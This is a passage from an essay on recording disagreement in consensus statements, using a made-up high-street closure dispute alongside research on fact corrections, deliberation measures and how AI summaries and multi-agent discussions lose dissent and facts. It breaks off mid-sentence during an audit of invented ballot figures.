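The same dispute reads very differently in the three formats:

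| Format | How the high street text might read |
|---|---|
| One text with two explanations | "We agree that the street should be safer. When shopkeepers oppose the closure, they do not deny the danger. When residents support it, they do not deny that shops may lose trade." |
| Separate statements | "The residents state that the street should close. The shopkeepers state that it should stay open. Both want van access before opening time." |
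| Decision with a dissent | "The council will close the street. Three councillors dissent, because they believe that the whole town should bear the cost of a safer street." |

The first text sounds the friendliest but gives the council the least guidance. A mediator can combine the formats, using "do not deny" sentences to remove false suspicions and separate statements to describe the conflict. The council can add a dissent once it has decided.

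### Marking disagreement in an AI constitution

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a similar record for AI constitutions, the plain-text statements of values that developers use in training language models. They focus on models that a country builds for its own public, with Denmark as the example. They argue that because citizens disagree, a single agreed text would represent only some of them but be presented as a consensus.

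They would therefore have a deliberative body mark every provision in one of three ways. A provision is settled if the body can write it down without serious objection. Provisions based on human rights, and limits that no system may cross, are settled from the start. A provision is contested if informed people of good faith still disagree about it. The document then contains a primary wording and at least one minority wording, and records who proposed each, when, and why. A provision is underdetermined if the body deliberately leaves it for later interpretation, for example because the laws of two countries conflict.

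A provision has to meet three criteria before the body can mark it as contested:

- The disagreement persists after informed deliberation, so it isn't just a lack of information.
- It belongs to a constituency, meaning a recognisable group, and not only to individuals.
- It is about values or norms, not about a fact that evidence could settle.

Whoever asks for contested status has to show that the provision meets all three criteria. Beltoft and colleagues want the status to be rare, so that nobody can use it to avoid a hard decision. The body also reviews contested provisions regularly. It can mark one as settled if the disagreement has gone, or make a minority wording the primary one.

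"A 10% loss of takings is an acceptable price for a safer street" would pass, because residents and shopkeepers still disagree about it after the trial and both accept the trial's figure. Before the trial, "the closure would cut takings" would have failed the third criterion, but it was not settled, and nobody had deliberately left it to interpretation. The scheme has no label for an open factual dispute like this. Councils often have to act before the evidence arrives, so a mediator needs a further label, such as "awaiting evidence".

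The second criterion also has a drawback. If a tenth of the residents and a tenth of the shopkeepers share an objection, they may not count as a constituency, however strongly they feel. The third works only if people can separate facts from values, which is hard with words like "cruel".

The minority wording is part of the document and has the same standing as the primary wording. Beltoft and colleagues also want the same body to draft both. They expect that a minority text drafted by a different body would be worse written, which they call "a quiet way of losing an argument". Courts mostly avoid this problem because the dissenting judge is as practised a writer as the others, but a group of shopkeepers with no lawyer may not have that skill.

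When one body drafts the statement, its majority may not understand the view it is describing. The Vatican had to qualify a sentence that a joint committee wrote on behalf of Catholics. It seems sensible to have one body draft both versions, then let each constituency correct its own version before anyone approves the text.

Recording both versions lets readers check whether one group has captured the process. If the same group's view always ends up as the minority wording, they can see the pattern and ask why, which they couldn't do if the document contained only the winning text.

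Beltoft and colleagues tested their procedure in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Even when everyone was honest, the committee granted only 82% of the genuine claims that a provision was contested, because it could review just 20 items a round and fell behind. When some citizens submitted many false claims, it granted an average of 46% of the genuine ones. These numbers depend on the probabilities and the workload that the researchers chose. The simulation also had no separate constituencies and no actual wordings, so it doesn't test the second criterion or the drafting rule. But it shows how a real disagreement can go unrecorded because people have raised too many false ones.

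The team deliberately leaves open what a model should do under a contested provision. If someone asks a hospital's chatbot whether assisted dying is wrong, the model could lay out the range of reasonable views. It could also follow the primary wording by default, while a religious hospice chooses a minority wording for its own chatbot. Or it could decline to answer and pass the question to a member of staff, which the researchers think is often right in public services when the stakes are high. Leaving this choice to whoever trains and deploys the model keeps the constitution flexible, but it also weakens the promise of equal standing, because the minority wording will never affect an answer if every deployment follows the primary one.

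### What AI developers tell their models

The largest developers already have rules for contested questions. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to hold back its own opinions mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to argue for a position in terms that the people who hold it would recognise. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to describe significant views fairly and in their strongest form, and to give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

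To follow either set of rules, a model has to split the question first. "Should the town close the high street?" combines a factual question about takings, which can be answered for now from the trial, with a value question about how much the shops should have to lose. A model that doesn't separate them will either treat the whole question as contested and hedge about the trial's result, or treat it all as factual and present a value judgement as a finding.

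OpenAI's proportional rule also works better for facts than for values. A factual claim that few experts accept should usually get less space. But if the shopkeepers are a fifth of the town, applying the rule literally would give about a fifth of the answer to their view of how much loss is fair, even though they would bear the loss.

### What a good flag contains

A statement of what is still disputed should start with the disputed proposition, in one sentence that most of one side accepts and most of the other rejects. A topic such as "the impact on the shops" won't work, because nobody can accept or reject it. The sentence should also avoid ambiguous words, because if the two sides would apply it to different cases, they may be judging different claims.

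Each side's position comes next, in words that side accepts. The mediator drafts both positions and shows each to the people who hold it before anyone signs the text. It also helps to report how many people on each side answered and how many hold the position, since a summary can easily leave out a minority within a side.

The mediator should then state in the flag whether evidence could settle the dispute. If so, the mediator should name that evidence and report whether people have said it would change their minds. If no evidence seems likely to help, it is safer to write "we found no factual question whose answer would change either side's view" than to say that no evidence could settle the dispute, since somebody may still find such a question.

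Finally, readers need to know which decision depends on the disagreement. The churches could leave a great deal unresolved because they were deciding only about the old condemnations. If a dispute affects no decision, as with the colour of the bollards, it may not need a flag.

Here is a weak flag for the high street:

> The town broadly supports a safer high street. Some concerns remain about the impact on local businesses.

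A reader can't tell from "some concerns remain" who is concerned, how many of them there are, or what they would accept. The phrase also suggests a few worries that will fade. Mentioning broad support for safety first can lead the reader to assume that the closure has broad support too.

Suppose that the mediator asks everyone again after the trial. The rewritten flag might read:

> Residents and shopkeepers disagree about whether a safer high street is worth a 10% loss of takings. Of the 80 residents, 72 say it is, because nobody should risk injury so that shops can keep their trade. Of the 20 shopkeepers, 17 disagree, because the whole town would benefit while the shops alone would lose money. They do not deny that the street is dangerous. Both sides accept the trial's figure of 10%, though a longer trial could show whether the loss shrinks. Nine of the 17 shopkeepers would accept a loss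 of 5%, and the other eight would accept none. The council must decide whether to close the street. Only three shopkeepers accept the closure by itself, but 12 shopkeepers and 52 residents accept it if the residents also pay for the new car park. The two sides accept the closure and the payment only together.

The new version is several times as long, but the council can act on it. The council can pay for a longer trial, knowing that this could win over at most nine of the objecting shopkeepers, or it can adopt the package. If it closes the street without the payment, it will know whose objections it has overruled.

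## Whether settling the shared parts narrows the dispute

The rewritten flag tells the council what it can do, but producing it took votes, a trial and several drafts, so the town may reasonably ask what the work achieved. The best case for it is that it can correct mistakes that set people against each other. A shopkeeper might expect to lose a fifth of his takings, think the residents don't care about the shops, and not know that most of them support early van access. He then has several reasons to fight the closure, and each contains a mistake that somebody can correct once it is considered separately. He may change his mind as a result. Even if he doesn't, he will understand the residents better, and they can agree with him on what they are arguing about and arrange the van access together.

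A method could bring one of those four benefits without the others. Many experiments bear on the first, bringing opinions closer together, and their results are mostly discouraging.

### Correct facts, unchanged opinions

Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. The political scientist John Sides wrote in Good Authority that people in one of his studies estimated that 28% of the population was foreign-born, when the true figure was 12%. If people oppose immigration because they think there are so many immigrants, learning the right number should soften their views.

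Hopkins, Sides and Citrin tested this in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2016), using four national surveys between 2006 and 2010. Some respondents only guessed how many of every 100 people in the country were born abroad. Others read the correct figure, with or without guessing first. To keep respondents from feeling scolded, the researchers often presented the figure as a news story and asked whether they had heard it. Respondents then rated how immigration should change, from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot).

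In 2006, people who read the correct figure for the foreign-born population averaged 3.74 and those who only guessed it averaged 3.51, so the correct figure seemed to make people more restrictive. In 2008 it seemed to make them less restrictive, with averages of 3.53 for those who read it and 3.83 for those who only guessed. Two experiments in 2010 together gave a difference of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Across the seven experiments over 11 years in the published version of *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, the correct figure lowered people's estimates of the foreign-born population but had little effect on their attitudes.

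An average can hide movement in both directions. Suppose the town favours the closure by 60 to 40, and the trial then shows a 10% loss. Ten opponents had expected a heavier loss and can accept 10%, so they now support the closure. Ten supporters had expected hardly any loss and can't accept 10%, so they now oppose it. The count is still 60 to 40, although a fifth of the town changed their minds. Hopkins and colleagues checked for this by sorting 671 people by their first guess. The correction had much the same effect on people who had guessed below 10% as on those who had guessed above 35%, so they found no sign that opposite movements were cancelling out.

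They suggest that people may guess high because they dislike immigration, rather than dislike it because they guess high. If so, the number of immigrants was never a crux, and correcting people's estimates was bound to achieve little. A mediator would first have asked opponents whether a figure of 12% would change their view. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against correcting facts in general than against correcting facts that someone's conclusion depends on.

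In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested corrections of false impressions that Donald Trump gave during the 2016 presidential campaign. In the first experiment, people read an article about his convention speech, in which he suggested that crime was rising. Some versions added official statistics showing a long-term fall in crime, and some of those also had Trump's campaign chairman dismissing the statistics. The statistics made people's beliefs more accurate, even when the chairman's denial followed them. A second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, found that unemployment figures corrected beliefs even among Trump's supporters. Neither experiment measurably changed attitudes to Trump. But people's view of a candidate depends on much more than one statement, and we can't tell from the findings whether someone who learned that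 crime had fallen would want a different crime policy.

People can also agree on a fact but interpret it differently. Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007), in *Same facts, different interpretations*, followed Americans' views of the Iraq war as events unfolded. Most people held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts, but supporters of different parties interpreted them differently, and these interpretations drove their opinions of how the government was handling the war. Better-informed people were better at finding interpretations that supported their existing views. In the high street dispute, both sides may accept the 10% loss, but the shopkeeper may then say it will grow as customers form new habits while the resident says it will shrink, which gives the mediator a new sub-claim to settle.

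*Is Resistance Futile?*, a review of this research, finds that corrections can make factual beliefs more accurate, but finds only limited evidence so far that they change preferences or behaviour.

### Cases where opinions did move

In *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, Kustov and Landgrave (2023) argue that earlier corrections may have failed because they gave people irrelevant facts. When they told Americans how difficult it is to immigrate legally, support for more open policies rose. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020) describes an experiment in which people learned five correct statistics, including immigrants' rates of unemployment and imprisonment. They became less likely to say that immigrants had brought the country more disadvantages than advantages.

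A mediator can't tell from the subject of a fact whether it will change anyone's mind. Facts about who immigrants are, or what they go through, don't always matter more than how many there are. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected Americans' beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, which sounds just as relevant, and again found only a muted effect. The paper's subtitle mentions "shifting goalposts", the habit of moving to a new objection when the old one fails.

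The most encouraging result comes from *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (Stagnaro and Amsalem, 2025). In the experiment, a random subset of the 1,011 participants received a large set of facts for and against gun control, with a modest payment for learning them. People learned the facts that went against their views as well as those that supported them. Their opinions became more moderate, and the change was still visible a month later.

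Unlike the immigration experiments, this one gave people many facts, the facts favoured both sides, and people had a reason to study them. Any of these differences could explain the result. It might be the number of facts, since premises that have little effect individually can have a large effect together.

Movement on a scale is also hard to interpret. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that someone who goes from 7 to 4 after a short talk with a chatbot may have reconsidered, grown tired or deferred to an authority. An effect that lasts a month is probably not due to fatigue. The groups in the Habermas Machine experiments also moved closer together, but nobody had split their questions, so their convergence isn't evidence that splitting a question narrows the dispute.

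### Explaining how a policy works

A mediator might ask people to trace how a closure would affect traffic, shops and buses, hoping that the exercise makes them less sure. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) seemed to show this effect. The researchers asked 198 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each person then explained in detail how two of the policies work and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

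Their opinions moved as well. The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale:

$$E = |\text{rating} - 4|.$$

Among the 87 people who gave their opinion before and after, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, equivalent to one rating in eight moving one step towards the middle. In a second experiment, people who explained how a policy works became more moderate, but people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. This was encouraging for anyone who wants to replace slogans with causal claims.

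Later studies have not replicated the finding that explaining a policy moderates people's positions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three replications with 1,054 people in total. Participants again reported that they understood less after explaining, but their positions were no more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong, using more controversial policies, and found that positions were more extreme when people had explained their understanding. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records both papers as failures to replicate.

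The part that survives is still of some use, because someone who has just discovered that they can't explain how the closure would affect the buses may be more willing to wait for a trial. But Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that justifying a belief strengthens it. Argument mapping begins by asking people for their reasons, so it could strengthen the views it is meant to compare. Asking what would change their minds at least gives them less reason to defend themselves.

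### Understanding the other side

People can understand each other's arguments and still disagree. In the study of AI risk, the worried experts and the sceptics could summarise each other's arguments fairly well, yet their forecasts barely changed over eight weeks.

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, found a similar split between how people argue and what they think. People in Britain and the United States wrote down a political position and their reasons for it, and a language model replied with a counterargument. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it showed willingness to compromise, and whether its supposed author named a party. They judged 3,303 of the participants' answers, counting an answer as high-quality if it was respectful,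 made no partisan attack, and either gave a properly argued reason or offered to compromise.

Respect raised the chance of a high-quality answer by nine percentage points, evidence by six and willingness to compromise by five. The researchers estimated that the best combination raised it from 24% to 47%. Evidence and respect also made people more open to other views on the issue, but the researchers found no change in their political attitudes. A statement that describes both sides fairly may therefore improve the next public meeting without changing how people vote.

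Telling people what their opponents think has had small effects. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* describes an experiment around Brazil's 2022 elections in which participants estimated other people's opinions and then saw the correct figures. The gap between Lula supporters and Bolsonaro supporters narrowed on abortion and the Amazon, but the standardised effects were only 0.04 and 0.05. The effects on racial and social quotas were inconsistent.

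Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built CONSIDER, a prototype tool that aims for understanding rather than convergence. The user first chooses a specific question within a divisive topic such as abortion or immigration. One language model draws out the user's view and the values behind it, and the user corrects its summary. A second model writes a profile of a realistic opponent before the argument starts, so that the opponent doesn't gradually bend towards whatever the user says. A third model argues from this profile and tries to find out whether the two disagree about causes or about which values should come first. At the end, the user gets a list of agreements, disagreements, and possible agreements that never came up.

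The prototype helps one person at a time decompose a dispute. It can't look anything up, so it may correctly identify a factual dispute and still be unable to settle it. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026. The risks raised at their seminar include users treating the conversation as a contest and users becoming more convinced of what they already thought. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test whether people better understand their own position and the opposing one after using it.

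### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer call the third benefit meta-consensus, meaning agreement on the terms of a dispute without agreement on the answer. People may accept that the other side's values are legitimate, that its factual beliefs are credible, or that certain options are the ones worth choosing between. For example, a shopkeeper may vote to leave a street open while accepting that safety is a proper reason for closing it, that 10% is a fair estimate of the loss, and that the choice is between closing the street with the car park payment and leaving it open.

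The Deliberative Reason Index is a way to measure something close to this. Participants in a forum say how far they agree with a list of considerations, and they also rank the policy options. The researchers take the participants in pairs and ask whether two people who agree about the considerations agree about the options to the same degree. *Deliberative reason index* calls this intersubjective consistency. Here are three made-up pairs, with 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete opposition:

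| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A resident and a shopkeeper | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Two shopkeepers | 0.7 | −0.6 | 1.3 |

The resident and the shopkeeper are as consistent as the two residents, because their different reasons match their different choices. A group can therefore improve its score while its members still disagree about the policy. The two shopkeepers are less consistent, because they share their reasons but want opposite things. Perhaps one of them has misunderstood an option, or has a reason that isn't on the list, such as a plan to sell the shop.

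Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, applied the index to 19 deliberative forums. The index rose in the vast majority, by an amount that depended on conditions including group building. This result is more encouraging for decomposition than the experiments on opinions. By comparison, the South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear reactors hardly changed support for resuming construction, but that doesn't show whether people ended up with a clearer view of the choice.

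The index has weaknesses as a test of splitting. Deliberation involves much more than decomposition, so the rise may come from being with other people or having time to think. Participants can also become more consistent by adjusting their reasons to fit the option they already preferred. And whoever chooses the considerations has as much power over the result as whoever chooses the sub-claims.

Seeing a dispute clearly may also discourage the people in it. In experiments by Koçak and colleagues, onlookers thought a resolution was less likely when the parties differed over values, so residents and shopkeepers who learn that their real disagreement is over values could lose hope of settling it.

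### Acting on what the sides share

The fourth benefit only requires people to know that the other side accepts a claim, which they often don't. Nobody has to change their mind about the main question. *Correcting misperceptions of gun policy support can foster intergroup cooperation* reports experiments in which some Americans learned that majorities of both gun owners and non-owners support universal background checks and mandatory waiting periods. Others learned only that a majority of non-owners do. In the second experiment, another group also read that people misjudge this support because a vocal minority of gun owners dominates the discussion.

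According to the paper's title, the correction can make owners and non-owners more cooperative. The two main groups differed only in whether they heard about support among gun owners, so this is some evidence for reporting each side's approval separately, as a list of bridging claims should. But two popular measures are a small part of the argument over guns, and working together on them leaves the rest of the dispute unchanged.

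### Values that people refuse to trade

Once a mediator has isolated the core of a dispute, offering material benefits to the side that objects can fail badly if the objection concerns a sacred value. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* defines a sacred value by people's absolute adherence to it, and some researchers identify one by asking whether people would compromise it for material benefits. People who call a value non-negotiable are also more inclined to endorse extreme acts in its defence, including giving up their lives.

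*Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada* summarises an account by the anthropologist Scott Atran, who has studied why people support violent extremism. In his account, people ordinarily make trade-offs and respond to evidence. But when a position marks membership of a group that people identify strongly with and think is under threat, an offer to negotiate provokes them and makes them hold the position more firmly. New information that seems to threaten the group can have the same effect.

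Suppose the plan for the high street means moving a war memorial. The mediator isolates this clause, finds that only the families of the dead object to it, and offers them money for a new village hall. The families may take this to mean that the council has put a price on their dead, and people who were only unhappy may become determined opponents. Splitting the question makes this mistake easier because it shows the mediator exactly which objection the money would have to overcome.

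Few people feel that strongly about parking, and research on extremists may exaggerate the danger in a town. But the mediator can easily check by asking the families in private, before making any offer, whether anything would make the move acceptable. If they say no, the memorial should stay out of every package and be flagged as something they refuse to trade.

### A trial of the flag

None of the experiments described here compares a consensus statement that has a flag with one that doesn't. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) gives reasons to expect a flag to be useful. For instance, when AI developers use a majority vote to settle disagreements among people who label hate speech, they can discard the judgement of those who know most about it. The paper recommends recording such disagreements and passing on people's justifications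 with their verdicts. But this argument concerns what a record can contain, and readers might still ignore the record.

A direct trial could have a language model write four texts about the same dispute, all from the same votes:

| | Without a flag | With a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Without shared claims | The proposal only | The proposal and what is disputed |
| With shared claims | The proposal and what both sides accept | The proposal, what both sides accept and what is disputed |

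Neutral details about the street would make the texts equally long. Each resident and shopkeeper would read one text, chosen at random. Comparing the rows would show the effect of the shared claims, and comparing the columns the effect of the flag. The bottom right text would show whether a flag spoils the goodwill the shared claims create or makes those claims more believable.

The researchers would need a separate measure for each benefit:

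- Opinions: people's view of the closure before reading, just afterwards, and a month later.
- Understanding: their estimates of how many people on the other side hold each position, checked against the votes.
- The dispute itself: a sentence in their own words saying what the two sides disagree about, which judges who don't know which text they read compare with the flag.
- Action: whether they actually turn up to a joint meeting about van access, since saying that one would go costs nothing.

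They should also ask how likely people think a settlement is, in case the flag discourages them.

Small effects on opinion need a large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two texts at the usual 5% significance level, when answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each text needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

readers. If $\sigma$ is 1, a difference of 0.1 on a five-point scale, the size that the combined immigration experiments of 2010 couldn't tell from zero, takes about 1,570 readers per text, or nearly 6,300 in all. A difference of 0.3 takes about 175 per text. No single town has enough shopkeepers for the larger trial, so it would have to cover many towns and several kinds of dispute, including some in which one side refuses to trade. The researchers should go back once each council has decided, because people who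 read only the shared claims may have expected a different decision, and may trust the next statement less.

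## How a decomposition can hide the core, and how to check

A list of shared claims can mislead even when every claim is true and every vote is genuine. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further and argues that every consensus excludes somebody.

### The charge against consensus

Mouffe was answering Rawls and Habermas, who both thought that free and equal citizens could reach more than a bargain between interests if they reasoned fairly in public. Habermas's followers accept that real discussions fall short of this ideal, but blame practical limits, such as people's difficulty in setting their own interests aside. Mouffe thinks the ideal is impossible in principle, because people can reason together only if they already share ways of living and judging, and because power is part of all social relations. She concludes that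 "every consensus exists as a temporary result of a provisional hegemony", meaning roughly an arrangement of power that enough people accept as legitimate for now.

Mouffe argues that a discussion ends only when somebody decides to end it, and that this decision rules out other possibilities. She accepts such decisions but objects when people attribute them to reason or morality, because then nobody takes responsibility for what was excluded. If a council closes a street and announces that "the town has reached agreement", a shopkeeper who still objects looks unreasonable rather than outvoted. Mouffe warns that too much emphasis on consensus makes people lose interest in politics, or drives their passions into conflicts that democratic institutions can't manage.

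Mouffe would prefer opponents to treat each other as adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, and they can't settle that disagreement by argument. She calls this a "conflictual consensus".

Knops (2012) replies that she contradicts herself, because she uses rational arguments to defend the universal claim that rational consensus is impossible, and because her own model needs agreement on basic political principles. This is a fair objection to the word "impossible", but it doesn't affect the weaker claim that some consensus statements hide a loser. That weaker claim is enough to give a mediator reason to worry.

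### The worry about a "consensus machine"

In *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly asks whether the Habermas Machine merely finds wording that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved. He asks this because its designers measured whether people endorsed the statements and moved closer together, but not whether they came to understand or respect their opponents. He also fears that people who regard the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically, and that it could then become a tool for producing consensus rather than for deliberation.

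Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the procedure cannot end in a finding that two positions are irreconcilable. He points out that Habermas himself allows for that outcome and asks only that people be open to agreement. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement such a system generates.

Palomo Hernández also looks at where the questions came from. A language model wrote them from examples supplied by the designers, who then removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive answers. One example asked whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which could suggest that those taxes have already risen a lot. He concedes that a group could use the machine on its own questions. Wichers argues in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that the decision to optimise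 for agreement is itself political, because the designers make it before anyone has deliberated.

The machine's designers, Tessler and colleagues, partly answer this criticism by describing its statements as proposals that participants can criticise, revise or reject, and by allowing for statements that record a disagreement. Some critics also confuse a statement with an agreement. A round always produces a winning statement, but participants can still rate it poorly, and opinion on Brexit did not move. Even so, each round of the published experiments ended with a choice between two group statements, so the critics are right that participants could not choose "we can't agree".

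### What a flag answers

Flagging a disagreement answers the part of the criticism that is about hiding it. Mouffe wants politics to admit what it excludes, and a mediator can use the flag to record who disagrees, how many they are and what they object to. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly draws on philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and the later Rawls to argue that real conflicts of value should stay visible when people deliberate.

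Wichers thinks AI could help by mapping conflicts without choosing a side. She describes Team Mirai, a new Japanese party whose chatbot collected more than 6,000 suggestions from voters. People wanted relief from rising prices, but a significant minority doubted the tax cut that other parties were promising. Team Mirai took up the minority's view and won 11 seats. If it had asked the chatbot for one statement that everyone could support, the statement might have left out these doubts.

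The rest of Mouffe's charge still stands, because somebody chose the question, drew the line between the sides and decided when to stop. In the high street dispute, the mediator asked residents and shopkeepers. A van driver who lives elsewhere belongs to neither group and so doesn't appear in the flag, while a shopkeeper who lives above the shop belongs to both. Mouffe holds that politics creates such identities rather than finding them, so a mediator who sorts a town into two sides may help to create that division.

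A flag doesn't give the losers any power either. Wichers values democracy because people who lose a decision keep their standing and can challenge it later through opposition rights and courts. A mediator can partly imitate this by naming who chose the question and the sides, and by asking the council to set a date for reviewing its decision. These steps make the exclusion easier to contest but don't undo it.

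### How the conflict gets lost

A mediator can hide a conflict without meaning to, most simply by choosing easy claims. If people vote on 60 claims and the mediator publishes the 12 that both sides accept, nothing in the text is false, but readers don't learn about the other 48. Software can do the same by default. Wichers notes that Polis highlights statements with support across groups, which makes divisive ones less visible. Vague claims can also lengthen the list of shared claims, and the choice of premises can reverse the result.

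Some subjects may never be put to a vote. The public code of Team Mirai's chatbot contained a list of blocked words that limited its answers on some issues. Wichers couldn't determine whether the party knew about the list. A mediator should therefore publish how many claims people voted on, who proposed them and what the software filtered out.

Mediators also go wrong by counting agreements without considering how much each one matters. Residents and shopkeepers may agree about benches, bins and bicycle racks, and a simple count gives each of these the same weight as the closure. The count also depends on how finely the claims are split. "The street needs wooden benches with backs" can become three agreements, while the core remains a single disagreement. Sorting the list by approval then unintentionally puts the conflict last.

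Summarising also tends to soften the wording. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with summaries of them written by three AI browsers. The summaries toned down the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed any, and added anger to 2.3% of the others. They were more neutral than the original for 34.8% of negative articles, and more negative for 8.8% of neutral ones. News readers may welcome this, but softening the wording can also remove a claim. If a shopkeeper says "this will finish us" and a model writes that businesses have concerns, the summary leaves out his prediction that his shop will close, which the mediator could have checked against his accounts.

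Models can also exaggerate what people say. *Stance Drift* (2026) measured how a writer's stance changes when a language model mediates the message. All nine models made the stance more extreme more often than more moderate. GPT-5.4 preserved it in 59% of cases, made it more extreme in 33% and more moderate in 0.2%. Exaggeration hides the core too, so a mediator can't correct a model's draft just by choosing stronger words. "The shopkeepers reject any closure" is wrong, however frank it sounds, if nine of them would accept one that cost them 5% of their takings.

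### Dissent and facts that disappear

Summaries can lose dissent. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the 18 models did worse at capturing the opinions of people who said their view differed from most. The study also used software to find unusual opinions, by grouping all the opinions by stance or topic and picking out those whose meaning was least like their neighbours'. Most models captured these less well too, with an average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for how AI changes people's lives.

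Only about 9% of the people identified by either method were identified by both. People who felt unusual often held common views, such as one who wanted more data before judging tariffs. Another person made the rare argument that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but did not feel unusual. Giving a model more opinions does not solve the problem, since the summaries improved up to about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

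Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using language models to bring deliberation to far more people, but they warn that minority views are often scarce in the models' training text and in the summaries the models write. One remedy is to combine the opinions before writing the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) makes this an explicit part of summarising. A mediator who counts the votes on each side before asking a model for a draft does something similar.

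The losses can be much larger when models discuss an issue among themselves. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured them with a test called DelibTrace. GPT-5 broke each of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements, and marked as critical those whose omission could change how someone interprets or judges the issue. Each model agent received some of the facts and a starting position, "yes" or "no". The agents then held three rounds of discussion, and the researchers checked which facts still appeared in anyone's answer.

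By the end, the agents had lost between 22% and 72% of the critical facts. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, had the worst results, while Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between 22% and 38%. Discussion caused much of this loss. In one comparison on the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts when they talked to each other, and 19% when they answered three times without interacting.

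The surviving facts could mislead even though each was true. The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether the facts that all the agents still mentioned would give a misleading picture, and it judged that they would for 97% of the dilemmas and 90% of the news stories. These figures probably exaggerate the danger for a mediator's list, because each agent started with only some of the facts, so few facts could be common to all. But a mediator who keeps only what everyone accepts can lose conditions and exceptions in the same way. For example, "Both sides want vans to have early access" is true but misleading if the shopkeepers want it only as a condition of a closure they oppose.

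Telling the agents to be stubborn preserved more of the disagreement but hardly any more of the facts. Likewise, a flag could accurately record that 17 shopkeepers object even after their reasons have been lost. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of the evidence outside the discussion. An argument map that links to the speakers' words already provides one. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that every discussion must leave something out, and that they haven't yet established how much loss is harmful.

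*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five model agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The discussions were comparable in quality to human deliberation, but the agents began with only about a third of the human groups' diversity. The agents' answers then grew further apart, whereas those of Wan and colleagues' agents converged. The starting points may explain the difference, since Wan and colleagues assigned their agents opposing positions, while Flechtner's agents began close together. In both cases, the discussion was a poor substitute for asking the people who disagree.

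### An audit on invented figures

A mediator can test a finished list with a few calculations on the ballots. Every figure in this example is invented. In another town, 50 members of a residents' group and 50 members of a traders' association vote on six claims and on the policy itself:

| | Residents who accept it (of 50) | Traders who accept it (of 50) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
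| The street is dangerous now | 48 | 47 | 2 |
| Vans need access before opening time | 47 | 46 | 2 |
| Disabled parking must stay close by | 46 | 48 | 4 |
| Traders need six months' notice | 45 | 49 | 8 |
| The council should publish its traffic counts | 48 | 47 | 2 |
| Safer walking is worth a 10% loss of takings | 45 | 5 | 80 |
| Policy: close the street to cars | 44 | 7 | 74 |

The mediator can truthfully announce "agreement on five points of six". The average gap on the six claims is only about 16 points. If the mediator adds ten more easy claims, each with a gap of 2 points, the announcement becomes "agreement on 15 points of 16" and the average gap falls to about 7, even though nobody has changed their mind.

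The audit starts with the policy. It has the support of 88% of the residents and 14% of the traders, a gap of 74 points. The mediator then looks only at people who accept all five shared claims. There are 40 on each side, of whom 35 residents and 6 traders back the policy, so the gap is

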